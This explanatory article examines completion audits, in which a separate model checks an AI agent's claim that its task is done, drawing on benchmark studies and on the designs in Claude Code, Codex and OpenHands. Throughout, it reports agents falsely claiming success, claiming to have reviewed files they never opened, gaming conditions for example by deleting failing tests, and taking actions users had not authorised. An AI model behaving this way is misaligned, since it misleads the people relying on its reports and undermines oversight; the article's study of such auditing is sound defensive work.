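# Using a separate language model to audit an AI agent's claim that its task is complete

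## What a completion audit decides and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that pursues an objective over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or a database. When it stops, it usually states that it has met the objective. This completion claim can be a sentence addressed to the user or a value written to a status field. In a completion audit, a separate model call, the auditor, checks the claim and returns a verdict, which is at minimum accept or reject. Developers add such audits because agents often claim completion while the work is unfinished, an error called false success, and because the person who asked for the work may rely on the claim without checking the work.

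### One small task

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to write a function that converts dates from one format to another, along with a test for it, and says the task is done only when the project's whole test suite passes. The agent writes both and runs the new test, which passes. It then reports that the function is in place and that all tests pass. But it didn't run the rest of the suite, where two older tests now fail because they depended on a module the agent edited. The completion claim is false, even though the function exists and the new test passes, because the task required the whole suite to pass.

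The transcript is the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. In this case it contains one test command with its output, and no run of the full suite. A careful reader could see that the claim lacks support, but would have to run the suite to learn that two tests fail.

An agent can do real work and pass relevant tests but still claim to have done more than it has. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe such cases in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, a study of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. In one session, the agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a code repository and reported "Done". But the developer's request concerned a branch in a contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed the changes elsewhere. In another session, the agent had to make sure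 that a database migration created the same indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. It announced that all tasks were complete after two tests passed, but the code exited before creating the indexes for one kind of table, which the tests did not cover.

### What the auditor receives and returns

An auditor needs the objective and some evidence of what happened, which in the simplest setup is the transcript. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gave auditors the full transcript of a customer-service conversation and asked whether the agent had completed the user's task. The auditor had to return a single line with two fields, completed (true or false) and confidence (a number between 0 and 1).

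A commercial version runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that the user types a condition, such as that all tests in a certain folder pass and the automatic style check is clean. Each time the agent finishes a turn, the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns a verdict of "not yet met", "met" or "impossible" with a short reason. After "not yet met", the agent starts another turn, guided by the reason. The loop ends after "met", which the software records as a goal achieved, or "impossible", which it records as a goal failed. The auditor has no tools, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. In the date example, a developer who set the condition "the whole test suite passes" would rely on the agent to run the suite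 and on the auditor to notice if it had not.

Some auditors return a more detailed verdict than accept or reject. The detector that Yang and colleagues built reads the agent's final report and the transcript up to that point, and picks out the statements that these records can confirm or contradict. It labels each one faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and a reason. In the date example, if it worked correctly, it would label the statement that the function exists faithful and the statement that all tests pass unfaithful. These labels help whoever has to repair the work. But a person or a program must still use them to decide whether to stop or continue, and errors are simplest to count when the verdict is accept or reject.

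Counting the audit's errors also requires a reference outcome, which is the best available independent answer to whether the task was done. It may come from tests, the state of a database or human experts. This answer can be imperfect, as one of the robot tasks below illustrates.

### How often completion claims are false

Advani counted false success in 9,876 transcripts from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The agents came from eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have newer successors. The benchmark compares the final state of the environment with the state the task calls for, so the reference outcome does not depend on anything the agent wrote. By this measure, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

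A failed run is a false success only if the agent claims to have completed the task. Advani sorted the failures by checking their closing messages against two lists of phrases, one of assertions of completion ("successfully", "all set", a refund of a stated amount) and one of admissions and hand-offs ("I cannot", a transfer to a human). Failures that matched only the first list were counted as false successes, those that matched only the second as honest failures, and those that matched both or neither as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. The method is crude, but when a human annotator labelled 200 of the false successes and honest failures, the annotator's labels matched the method's in 91.5% of cases.

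False success made up 45% of the failures in the airline domain, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated user can check the state of the system independently, whereas in the other two domains only the agent has access to it. Advani suggests only as a hypothesis that agents are less likely to claim success falsely when someone else can check, because telecom is the only domain of this kind, contains just 15 false successes, and differs from the others in further ways.

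The share of failures that were false successes varied even more between models than between the two similar domains. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, roughly 30 to 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Advani read these chains in the failed runs and found arguments that the requested action should have worked, rather than checks that it had.

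All of these percentages are shares of failures, but someone who has just received a completion claim needs to know what share of claims are false. If every successful run in Advani's corpus also ended with a claim, there were 8,762 claims, of which 616, or 7%, were false. Counting every ambiguous case as a false claim would raise this to 11%. By domain, the figure is about 11% for airline, 12% for retail and less than 1% for telecom. These shares are low because the agents succeeded at most of their tasks. For an agent that fails more often, a larger share of claims will be false, even if it is no more likely to claim success when it fails.

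For a second corpus Advani used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in email, payment, music and shopping apps, where the agent closes a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a status field. The agent had written "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. This figure is dated, since the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from around 2024. Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs because the only status they ever wrote was "success". A status that never varies gives no information about whether a run succeeded, and neither does the verdict of an auditor that accepts every claim.

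More recent figures come from *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot by writing programs, in 25 tasks such as stacking bowls or hanging a mug on a rack. The agent sees camera images and contact readings, and it ends the attempt with a call that contains a report and a yes-or-no claim of success. A hidden program then compares the claim with the physical outcome. For a task in which the robot has to put bread into a skillet, Lyu and colleagues replaced the check inherited from an earlier benchmark because it could have passed bread that the gripper was still holding above the pan.

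They tested nine configurations, each a model and the software that runs it, on 75 attempts each. The table gives their counts for the three most successful configurations and for all nine combined. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Configuration | Failed attempts | False success claims (share of failures) | All success claims | Share of success claims that were true |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
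| GPT-6 Astra, in Codex CLI | 20 of 75 | 3 (15.0%) | 57 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5, in the shared reference software | 38 of 75 | 13 (34.2%) | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 41 of 75 | 11 (26.8%) | 41 | 73% |
| All nine configurations | 491 of 675 | 74 (15.1%) | 247 | 70% |

The 15.1% in the bottom row makes the agents look somewhat more reliable than they were, because it is a share of all 491 failed attempts. In 345 of those, the agent made no claim, nearly always because it ran out of tool calls or simulated time first. In the 146 failures where it did give an answer, it falsely claimed success about half the time. Gemini 3.6 Flash made 19 false success claims and succeeded only 15 times, so most of its success claims must have been false. In only two of the 675 attempts did an agent succeed but report failure.

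The counts for single configurations, such as three false claims in 20 failures, are too small to rank the configurations precisely. Judging from a few camera images whether a mug hangs on its hook may also be harder than reading a database record. Still, about one in twenty success claims was false even with GPT-6 Astra, which is among the strongest models available.

A completion claim can also misstate what work the agent did, even if it is right about the result. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve current models to review collections of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. They counted a file as read if the transcript showed that even one line of it had entered the agent's context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8%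 ended with an explicit claim to have reviewed everything, and another 27.5% ended with a report that did not disclose the gap. The share of incomplete runs with an explicit false claim was 59.0% for Claude Opus 5, 57.6% for GPT-5.6-sol and 9.8% for Grok-4.6, although most of Grok's other incomplete runs ended without mentioning the gap.

Runs that made an explicit false claim missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that had touched every file. These rates do not carry over to ordinary work, because the researchers built large, scattered collections of files after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably, and they developed the tasks mostly against Claude Opus. An agent that skipped a file but found every defect has made a false completion claim if its objective was to read every file, but it may have finished if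 its objective was to find the defects. An auditor can only judge against the objective it receives, so a loosely worded objective leaves it to choose between such readings.

Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports sampled from real, everyday coding sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. That figure includes reports on finished work that gave a wrong count or a mistaken technical explanation, so it is not a rate of false success. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or corrected after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work achieved. Users can challenge only the errors they notice, so the share of overstatements may differ among errors that nobody caught. After a user objected, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

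The share of completion claims that are false ranges from under 1% to more than half, depending on the agent and the task. An audit's usefulness depends on this share as well as on the auditor.

### How to count an auditor's errors

An auditor can make two kinds of error, and they have different costs. It can reject a true claim, in which case the agent goes back to work on something already finished. It can accept a false one, in which case the unfinished work passes as done. The true acceptance rate is the share of finished tasks that the auditor accepts. The false acceptance rate is the share of unfinished tasks that it accepts. The first should be high and the second low. Their difference is the auditor's discrimination, which statisticians know as Youden's index:

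discrimination = true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate

A discrimination of 1 means the auditor's verdict is always right. A discrimination of 0 means it accepts finished and unfinished work equally often, so its verdict carries no information. An auditor that rubber-stamps, accepting nearly everything, has a discrimination close to 0, however high its true acceptance rate is.

Take 1,000 completion claims of which 700 are true, about the proportion in the robot experiments when all nine configurations count together. Suppose that the auditor accepts 94% of the true claims and 54% of the false ones. (These two rates have their origin in an experiment on auditor capability, which comes up further on.)

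| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| True claims | 658 | 42 | 700 |
| False claims | 162 | 138 | 300 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The auditor accepts 820 claims, of which 658, or 80%, are true. Without an audit, the user would have accepted all 1,000 claims, of which 70% are true. The audit stops 138 of the 300 false claims and lets 162 through, but it also sends back 42 finished tasks. Its discrimination is the acceptance rate for true claims minus the rate for false ones, 0.94 − 0.54 = 0.40.

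The general rule is easiest to state in odds. The odds that a claim is true are the number of true claims divided by the number of false ones, here 700 to 300, or 2.33. Acceptance keeps a fraction of the true claims equal to the true acceptance rate, and a fraction of the false claims equal to the false acceptance rate. Therefore

odds after acceptance = odds before × (true acceptance rate ÷ false acceptance rate)

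In the example, the multiplier for an acceptance is 0.94 ÷ 0.54 = 1.74. It raises the odds that the claim is true from 2.33 to 4.06, which is again a probability of 80%. For a rejection, the multiplier is the ratio of the two rejection rates, 0.06 ÷ 0.46 = 0.13, and the odds fall from 2.33 to 0.30. About 23% of the rejected claims are true, or 42 out of 180.

Because the multiplier acts on the prior odds, the probability that an accepted claim is true depends on how often the agent's claims are true to begin with. If the same auditor checked GPT-6 Astra's success claims in the robot tasks, 95% of which were true, an accepted claim would be true 97% of the time. If only 30% of an agent's claims were true, an accepted claim would be true 43% of the time, so it would still more likely be false. A user who sees only the word "accepted" cannot tell which case applies.

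Discrimination does not determine the multiplier either. A strict auditor that accepts 44% of true claims and 4% of false ones again has a discrimination of 0.40, but its multiplier is 11, and 96% of the claims it accepts in the example are true. However, it sends back 392 finished tasks, while the other auditor sent back 42. The better choice depends on how much harm each error does. Another run may cost a few cents of computing time, or it may lead the agent to damage work that was already correct. Accepting a false claim that a customer received a refund does more harm than that. Reporting both acceptance rates is therefore better than reporting discrimination alone.

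Accuracy, the share of verdicts that agree with the reference outcome, is the measure most likely to mislead. The auditor that accepts 94% of true claims and 54% of false ones gives the right verdict on 796 of the 1,000 claims, an accuracy of about 80%. An auditor that accepts every claim without reading it would score 70% on the same claims, and 95% if 95% of them were true.

The false acceptance rate of a single verdict can understate the risk in a loop that ends at the first acceptance. In a loop like Claude Code's, the auditor gives a verdict after every turn until it finds the condition met. Suppose the task remains unfinished throughout and the auditor wrongly accepts it with probability 0.54 each time. If the verdicts were independent, the chance of a wrong acceptance within three rounds would be 1 − 0.46³, or 90%. In practice they will not be independent, because the same auditor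 reads largely the same record each time and may repeat its earlier answer. A useful rejection also gives the agent a chance to do the missing work before the next verdict.

Some auditors, such as Advani's, return a confidence, and the user must choose a threshold above which a claim is accepted. Each threshold gives its own pair of acceptance rates. Researchers often summarise the results across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen finished task as more likely complete than a randomly chosen unfinished one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, and 1 means the auditor rated every finished task above every unfinished one. By this measure, the auditors that Advani tried on the customer-service transcripts did only somewhat better than guessing, if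 at all.

### Who should decide that a task is done

There are three main views on how to decide whether a task is complete. The first is that a fresh model, one that did not do the work, can decide by reading the transcript. Anthropic designed the goal command this way. The second is that the auditor must inspect the finished work by opening the files, querying the database or running the program, because the transcript contains only what the agent happened to bring into it. The third is that executable checks, such as test suites or database queries, should decide without any model's judgment.

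Their supporters disagree about how much of the necessary evidence a transcript contains, and whether a model can read an agent's confident account of its own work without being swayed. They also disagree about whether a small, cheap auditor can judge a stronger agent's work, and how much of a typical objective a program can test. When a model gives the verdict, another question is what the user gains from knowing which model it was.

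## The view that a fresh model reading the transcript is enough

People who favour this design blame most false completion claims on the fact that, in ordinary agents, the model that did the work also decides whether it is finished. Sean Brownell, a solutions director at the software company Sprinklr, told VentureBeat in May 2026 that "the model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it's done." By the time that model stops, its context is full of its own plans and descriptions of what it did. Advani found an example in Qwen's failed runs, where the model gave reasons why an action should have worked but never checked that it had. A model that starts with an empty context has no such plans behind it. It is given a record of the work and asked only whether the objective has been met.

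The auditor in this design cannot open a file or run a test, but this limits it less if it treats missing evidence as a reason to reject. In the date-conversion task, such an auditor can reject the claim because the transcript contains no run of the full suite. The agent then has to run the suite, and the failures appear in the transcript in time for the next audit. The auditor also doesn't depend entirely on the agent's word, because the output of a test command comes from the test program.

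The design is also easy to set up, since the user writes a sentence instead of a script, and it costs little to run because the auditor can be a small model. Anthropic says the audits in Claude Code typically cost a negligible amount compared with the agent's own turns.

### How Claude Code and OpenHands run the audit

Claude Code's goal command, `/goal`, accepts a condition of up to 4,000 characters. The software also gives this text to the agent as its first instruction, so work starts at once. In the date task, with the condition that the whole test suite passes, a loop that worked well might go like this:

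1. The agent writes the function and its test, runs only the new test, and stops. The auditor answers "not yet met", because nothing in the conversation shows the whole suite running.
2. The agent takes that reason as guidance and runs the suite. Two older tests fail. If the agent stops here, the auditor again answers "not yet met" and names the two failures.
3. The agent repairs the module and runs the suite again, and every test passes. The auditor answers "met", and the software clears the goal.

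If a background command is still running when a turn ends, Claude Code postpones the audit until a turn ends with nothing running. If the agent keeps answering the auditor for several turns without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user with the goal still set. This blocks one easy way to wear an auditor down, arguing with it instead of working. If the auditor mistakenly returns a verdict of "impossible", the agent abandons a task it could have finished, but at least nobody mistakes unfinished work for finished work.

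OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for building coding agents, has a similar loop with a more detailed verdict. According to OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop*, the agent works until it calls a finish action. The software then converts the conversation to plain text, with each message labelled by the role of its sender, and sends it to the auditor together with the objective. The auditor returns three fields:

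- `score`, a number from 0 to 1, is the probability that the full objective is provably done.
- `complete` is true or false.
- `missing` is a short description of what remains.

If `complete` is true, the loop stops. Otherwise the software sends the agent the text in `missing` and starts another round, up to 10 rounds by default. When the rounds run out, the loop returns the status "capped" instead of "complete", so a program that uses the result can distinguish an accepted task from one that ran out of attempts. None of the fields identifies the model that gave the verdict.

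OpenHands puts the burden of proof on the agent. Its auditor looks for authoritative evidence, such as file contents, command output or test results, and a bare statement that the tests pass should not count. If the software cannot parse the auditor's verdict, it records a score of 0 and treats the task as not complete, so a garbled answer leads to another round of work instead of letting an unfinished task through. To save tokens, the software leaves the agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) out of the transcript. The auditor therefore won't see a rule given there, such as never to touch a certain folder, unless the objective repeats it.

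The auditor in these loops always has a separate context from the agent, but it need not be a different model. The example code from OpenHands uses GPT-5.5 for both, and its stated reasons for running separate instances are to track the auditor's cost and avoid shared state. The toolkit described in Strands Agents' *GoalLoop* creates a new auditor for each attempt and uses the agent's own model unless the developer chooses another. By default, Claude Code instead uses a small, fast model as the auditor, the same one it uses for minor jobs such as naming sessions.

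Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, uses a weaker variant. According to the company's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, a lightweight model checks after every turn whether the agent's last response satisfies the goal. That response is the agent's own account of its work, and it may summarise the test output or leave it out. An auditor that relies on it loses much of the advantage of reading a transcript, which shows the output as the test program printed it.

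### Writing a condition that the transcript can prove

To make a completion condition checkable from the transcript, Anthropic recommends naming one measurable end state, such as a test result or an empty queue, and stating how the agent should prove it, such as by running a command that must exit without an error. The condition should also list anything that must not change while the agent works.

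For the date task, "the converter works" gives the auditor nothing definite to check. "The whole test suite passes" is better, but an agent could satisfy it by deleting the two older tests that fail, or by pointing to a run from before its last edit. A tighter condition would require that the full test command exit without errors after the last code change, and that the output of `git diff`, which lists changes to files, show no changes to existing tests. Without the `git diff` output, the auditor would have to search the whole transcript for edits to the tests, and could miss one made by a script.

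OpenAI gives similar advice for the goal feature in Codex, its coding agent. *Using Goals in Codex* replaces the weak goal "Improve performance" with one that requires 95% of requests in a named benchmark to finish in under 120 milliseconds while the correctness tests still pass. The goal isn't met if the time only falls from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it falls below 120 but a correctness test fails. If the benchmark cannot run, Codex should report the obstacle rather than declare success. OpenAI also suggests stating which files and tools the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should give up and report that it is blocked.

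Even a careful condition may need several revisions, because models find ways to satisfy the words without doing the intended work. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes keeping a running list of these shortcuts and excluding each one from the next version of the prompt. One of the firm's goals asks for exactly one previously unreported critical vulnerability in a software library, reachable by a malicious remote user or server in the default configuration, which rules out bugs that appear only under unusual settings. A transcript can show at most that the agent searched for earlier reports and found none, which hardly proves that the vulnerability is previously unreported.

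Claude Code has no separate setting for the maximum number of turns in a goal, and Anthropic tells users to write a limit into the condition instead, such as "or stop after 20 turns". The agent reports its progress against the limit, and the auditor judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. Read literally, a condition with this clause is met after 20 turns whether or not the tests pass. A user who sees the goal recorded as achieved would have to read the reason to learn which part of the condition the auditor judged to be met.

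### Who declares a Codex goal complete

VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had separated the roles of doing a task and deciding when it was done, while OpenAI let the working model do both, although users could add their own evaluators. Brownell found it striking that two large AI companies had released the same command days apart and disagreed about who should declare a task done. Codex's goal command first appeared in version 0.128.0. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) wrote on 30 April that the command loops until Codex judges the goal complete or the token budget runs out. OpenAI made the feature generally available on 21 May, according to gihyo.jp (2026).

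OpenAI's documentation from that May and June supports the press report. According to its guide to goals, the working model can start a goal and mark it complete, while the user or the system controls pausing, resuming, clearing and budget limits. The guide describes no separate auditor. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a general page on using Codex, likewise states that Codex uses the text of the goal to decide whether the task is complete. In *Codex /goal Implementation*, the programmer patleeman (2026) found the same division in the code, where the model's tool for updating the goal's status can only set it to "complete".

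Codex does more to check completion than VentureBeat's statement that OpenAI "leaves the loop alone" suggests. When a turn ends with the goal still active, Codex can start another turn with a prompt that restates the objective and requires an audit before completion. The model must compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output. Under OpenAI's guide, the model can't mark a goal complete just because it believes the work is probably done. Reaching the budget doesn't count as completion either.

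Codex also has a kind of completion audit, but the agent audits its own work. One advantage over Claude Code's arrangement is that the working model has tools, so it can rerun the tests during the audit if it doubts a result, whereas Claude Code's auditor has to reject the claim and wait for the agent to rerun them. Whether self-auditing works as well as a separate auditor depends on how reliably an agent can recognize its own failures when the evidence is already in its context.

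### Evidence that a fresh reader notices more

The best evidence on that question comes from *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which tested two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 tasks with simulated robot arms. The tasks included solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and lining up dominoes so that they all topple. Each agent attempted every task through 13 control interfaces, for a total of 390 episodes per agent in this part of the study. After each reply that moved an arm, the agent received the latest images from all cameras. An episode ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of turns or time. A program then used the recorded positions of the objects to determine whether the task had succeeded, and the agent never saw the result.

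Bai and colleagues then asked a fresh auditor, GPT-6 Astra with an empty context, to decide whether the task had succeeded. They gave it some of the same evidence the agent had: the instruction, a hint, and the last images the agent received before it declared completion. The reported results cover 23 of the 30 tasks.

| | Claude Code (Claude Opus 5.5) | Codex (GPT-6 Astra) |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
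| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| False claims that the fresh auditor rejected (23 tasks) | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| True claims that the fresh auditor accepted (23 tasks) | 95.4% | 98.7% |
| Auditor's discrimination (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The Codex column is more informative because its agent and auditor are the same model. GPT-6 Astra declared these tasks complete while working, then recognised about four in five of the false claims when it saw the final images without the history. A more capable auditor cannot explain the difference. In the Claude Code column, the auditor is also a different model from another company, so the result mixes the effect of a fresh context with the effect of changing models.

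In one Codex episode with the dominoes, the agent's closing message mentioned that a blue domino had fallen during handling, but the agent still declared the task complete. The fresh auditor concluded from the same fallen domino that the chain would not topple. Bai and colleagues also report that the agents made most of their false claims without observing the scene again (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex).

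An audit with these numbers is useful. If claims on the 23 tasks were true as often as on all 30, the auditor's acceptance would raise the probability that a claim is true from 74% to 90% for Claude Code and from 78% to 95% for Codex. But Bai and colleagues chose the 23 tasks partly because the auditor could recognise success in them. They left out one task at which neither agent succeeded, and six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune or identifying which beaker holds acid. The auditor rejected many true completions on those six. This selection partly explains the high acceptance rates for true claims, and an auditor with only final images would do worse on the full set.

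The experiment is also better evidence for using a separate auditor than for having the auditor read the transcript. The auditor in RUIBench saw the camera images but none of the agent's messages, plans or closing report. An auditor in Claude Code or OpenHands reads all of those along with the tool outputs, and the agent's account might sway it. Claude Code also normally uses a small model as its auditor, not one as strong as GPT-6 Astra. Bai and colleagues did not ask the agents to reconsider within their original context, so some of the improvement may come from asking a plain question about success after the work has stopped, which is roughly what the Codex goal prompt does. The episodes used neither company's goal command, so the 70.9% does not measure how often a Codex goal ends in a false claim.

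Another result from RUIBench suggests that the question has to be about the whole task. Bai and colleagues gave Claude Code automatic checks on single actions, which reported whether a grasp or a placement had worked. Without these checks, the agent claimed completion in 14 of its 16 failed episodes (87.5%). With them, it did so in 13 of 16 (81.2%), and when the software also retried failed actions, in 15 of 20 (75.0%). Neither change made the agent succeed more often. Each condition had only 60 episodes, and differences this small in the rate of false claims could easily be chance. Still, the results show that an agent with accurate reports on its separate actions can be wrong about whether the whole task succeeded.

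*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found a similar gap, on a different task, between what models can judge and what they report. It tested models on 40 research questions drawn from newly accepted papers. When asked to judge whether the questions had been studied, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 98% as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. All six leading systems in the study had gaps of 30 to 90 percentage points. Using a fixed answer built from the model's judgment and separate checks of the papers it cited raised the share of plain answers to 95%. As in the Codex result, the model had the right judgment available but did not use it while producing something else. The study involved no agents or completion claims, and the fixed format accounted for part of the improvement, so it supports the case for a separate audit only by analogy.

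### What happens when the audit repeats

How much repetition adds to the risk of a wrong acceptance depends on whether the auditor repeats its errors. Suppose that a task remains unfinished throughout, and that each audit has a 9% chance of wrongly accepting it. This is a low rate compared with RUIBench, where the fresh auditor accepted 19.1% of Codex's false claims and 29.8% of Claude Code's. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten audits correctly reject the task is 0.91 multiplied by itself ten times, and the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is

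1 − 0.91¹⁰ = 0.61, or 61%.

If the errors are fully shared, the auditor gives the same answer every time. It accepts 9% of unfinished tasks at the first audit and never accepts the others, so after ten audits it has still accepted only 9%.

There are many possibilities between these two. For example, suppose that for 5% of unfinished tasks the auditor always accepts the claim of completion, perhaps because the transcript contains a misleading test result, and that for each of the others it has a 4.2% chance of accepting the claim per audit. The average chance of a wrong acceptance in a single audit is again 9%, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.042 = 0.09. After ten audits, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.958¹⁰), or 38%.

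| Number of audits | Independent errors | Partly shared errors (the example) | Fully shared errors |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 38% | 23% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 38% | 9% |
| 20 | 85% | 60% | 9% |

A real loop probably lies between the extremes, and closer to shared errors as long as the transcript changes little, because a decisive fact missing from the transcript is missing at every audit. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model judging an answer flagged it once the researchers also showed it the three source passages, which rereading the answer would not have supplied. The tasks that Bai and colleagues excluded also suggest shared errors, since the auditor's wrong rejections among all 30 tasks were concentrated in those with poor visual evidence.

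An auditor's general leniency also persists from one round to the next if the loop keeps using the same model. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a small pilot in which two Claude models checked the same answers for unsupported additions. Claude Haiku 4.5 found them at a rate of 0.25 in its own answers and 0.26 in a Llama model's. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them at rates of 0.56 and 0.41 in the same two sets. The verdict depended heavily on which model gave it. This alone doesn't show that errors repeat on the same tasks, because a lenient auditor could overlook different faults each time.

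The agent's response to each rejection keeps the auditor's errors from being fully shared across rounds. The agent adds new commands, outputs and explanations aimed at the auditor's last objection. These may complete the missing work, or they may only remove the stated objection and leave another fault in place. OpenHands keeps its follow-up messages in the same conversation, so the next audit can read the previous list of missing items, and an auditor that only checks off that list may accept too soon. The chance of a wrong acceptance could then rise from round to round, which none of the columns in the table accounts for.

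Limiting the number of rounds is a sensible precaution. OpenHands stops after 10 rounds by default, while a Claude Code user has to write the limit into the condition. Strands Agents has no limit on attempts or time unless the developer sets one, but it issues a warning about this when the loop is created.

The value of requiring two acceptances before the loop may stop also depends on how much the audits share errors. Two audits in a row would both wrongly accept an unfinished task 0.8% of the time (0.09 × 0.09) if their errors were independent, but 9% of the time, the same as a single audit, if their errors were fully shared. A second audit adds most when it uses something the first lacked, such as a different model or new evidence, gathered either by an auditor with its own tools or by a script that runs whenever the agent stops.

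## The view that the auditor must inspect the finished work itself

Supporters of inspection want the auditor to examine the work itself before it gives a verdict. When an agent overlooks part of its task, the transcript usually omits that part too, so an auditor that reads only the transcript has to notice what is missing.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of evidence that an auditor cannot get by reading the transcript. One is the state of the world, such as workspace files, database records, what is on the screen, or the result of executing a program. A log can look complete and still not match that state. The other is outside knowledge, such as whether a dosage in a medical report matches the current prescribing information.

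### Ranking evidence by how easily a mistaken agent gets it wrong

An auditor can draw on five kinds of evidence. The table ranks them by how easily an honestly mistaken agent could get them wrong, starting with the easiest, and gives a failure in the date task that each kind would not reveal.

| Evidence | What the auditor sees in the date task | A failure it misses |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| The agent's summary | "All tests pass" | The agent ran only the new test |
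| Output that the agent quotes | A pasted line, "48 passed" | The agent left out the next line, "2 failed" |
| Raw tool output | The full suite passing, as the test program printed it | The agent edited the module after that run |
| The final state | The code and tests as the agent left them | The code looks right, but two older tests fail when someone runs them |
| A check the auditor runs itself | The full suite passing on the final files | The function converts two-digit years wrongly, and no test covers them |

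An agent's summary can be no more accurate than its beliefs about its work. Quoted output also depends on what the agent chose to copy. Raw output comes from the test program, so the agent can only go wrong in which command it runs and when. The final state of the work doesn't depend on what the agent looked at, and a check run by the auditor doesn't depend on the agent's choice of command. However, the auditor may run the wrong check.

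The kinds of evidence at the bottom of the table can't replace those above them, because some failures can't be seen in the finished work. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent posts the user's sensitive code in a forum reply, then reports the correct fix. An auditor that compiled the repaired program would find nothing wrong. Agents took an action the user had not authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. This rate doesn't represent everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks around situations that tempt an agent to overstep.

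To find such actions, Zhang and colleagues gave their auditor the transcript and snapshots of the final state. For file and terminal tasks, a program also compared that state with the starting state. Without this comparison, an auditor that opens a folder sees only the remaining files and may miss that the agent deleted one.

### Why the auditor should read and run but not write

An auditor with tools could also repair the faults it finds. Suppose the auditor in the date task sees the two failures and edits the module until the tests pass. It is then accepting code it wrote, so the work again has no independent check. If the edit was a mistake, the auditor has also damaged work it was only supposed to judge. It is safer for the auditor to report the failures, leave the repair to the agent, and then check the agent's next claim.

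*Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a version of this restriction in a simulated world where the auditor is one of the characters. The auditor can walk up to the agent under test, ask it to fetch a coffee, and watch whether it does. But its tools for inspecting the scene and recent interactions cannot change the world or what the agent observes.

Running code without writing anything is harder, because a test suite creates temporary files and a carelessly written script may send an email or charge a card. The auditor therefore needs to run code in a disposable copy of the project, with a read-only database account and without credentials for services that act on the outside world.

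### What auditors gain from opening the work

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) named this approach in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. They had three coding agents, all running on GPT-4o, attempt 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving a generated image to a given folder at a given resolution. Three human experts judged each requirement and then debated until they reached a consensus, which took 86.5 hours in all. The auditor was a set of modules that mapped the project's structure, found the file a requirement referred to, read it, and decided whether the requirement was met.

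When judging the work of OpenHands, one of the three agents, an auditor with only the deciding module agreed with the human consensus on 65% of requirements. Agreement rose to 76% when the auditor also had a map of the project, to 82% when it could also read files, and to 90% when it could also locate the relevant file. On average, the individual experts agreed with their own later consensus on 86% of requirements.

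Zhuge and colleagues also varied whether the auditor received the record of the agent's work. On the OpenHands requirements, a plain model call agreed with the experts 60% of the time without the record and 71% with it. For the auditor that opened files, the record made almost no difference, with agreement at 90.4% without it and 90.2% with it. On the other two agents' work, the record raised that auditor's agreement by about three percentage points each.

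Without the record, the plain call erred mostly by rejecting requirements that had been met. It found that OpenHands had met 11% of the requirements, while the experts found 43%. An auditor that treats missing evidence as a reason to reject will make this kind of error.

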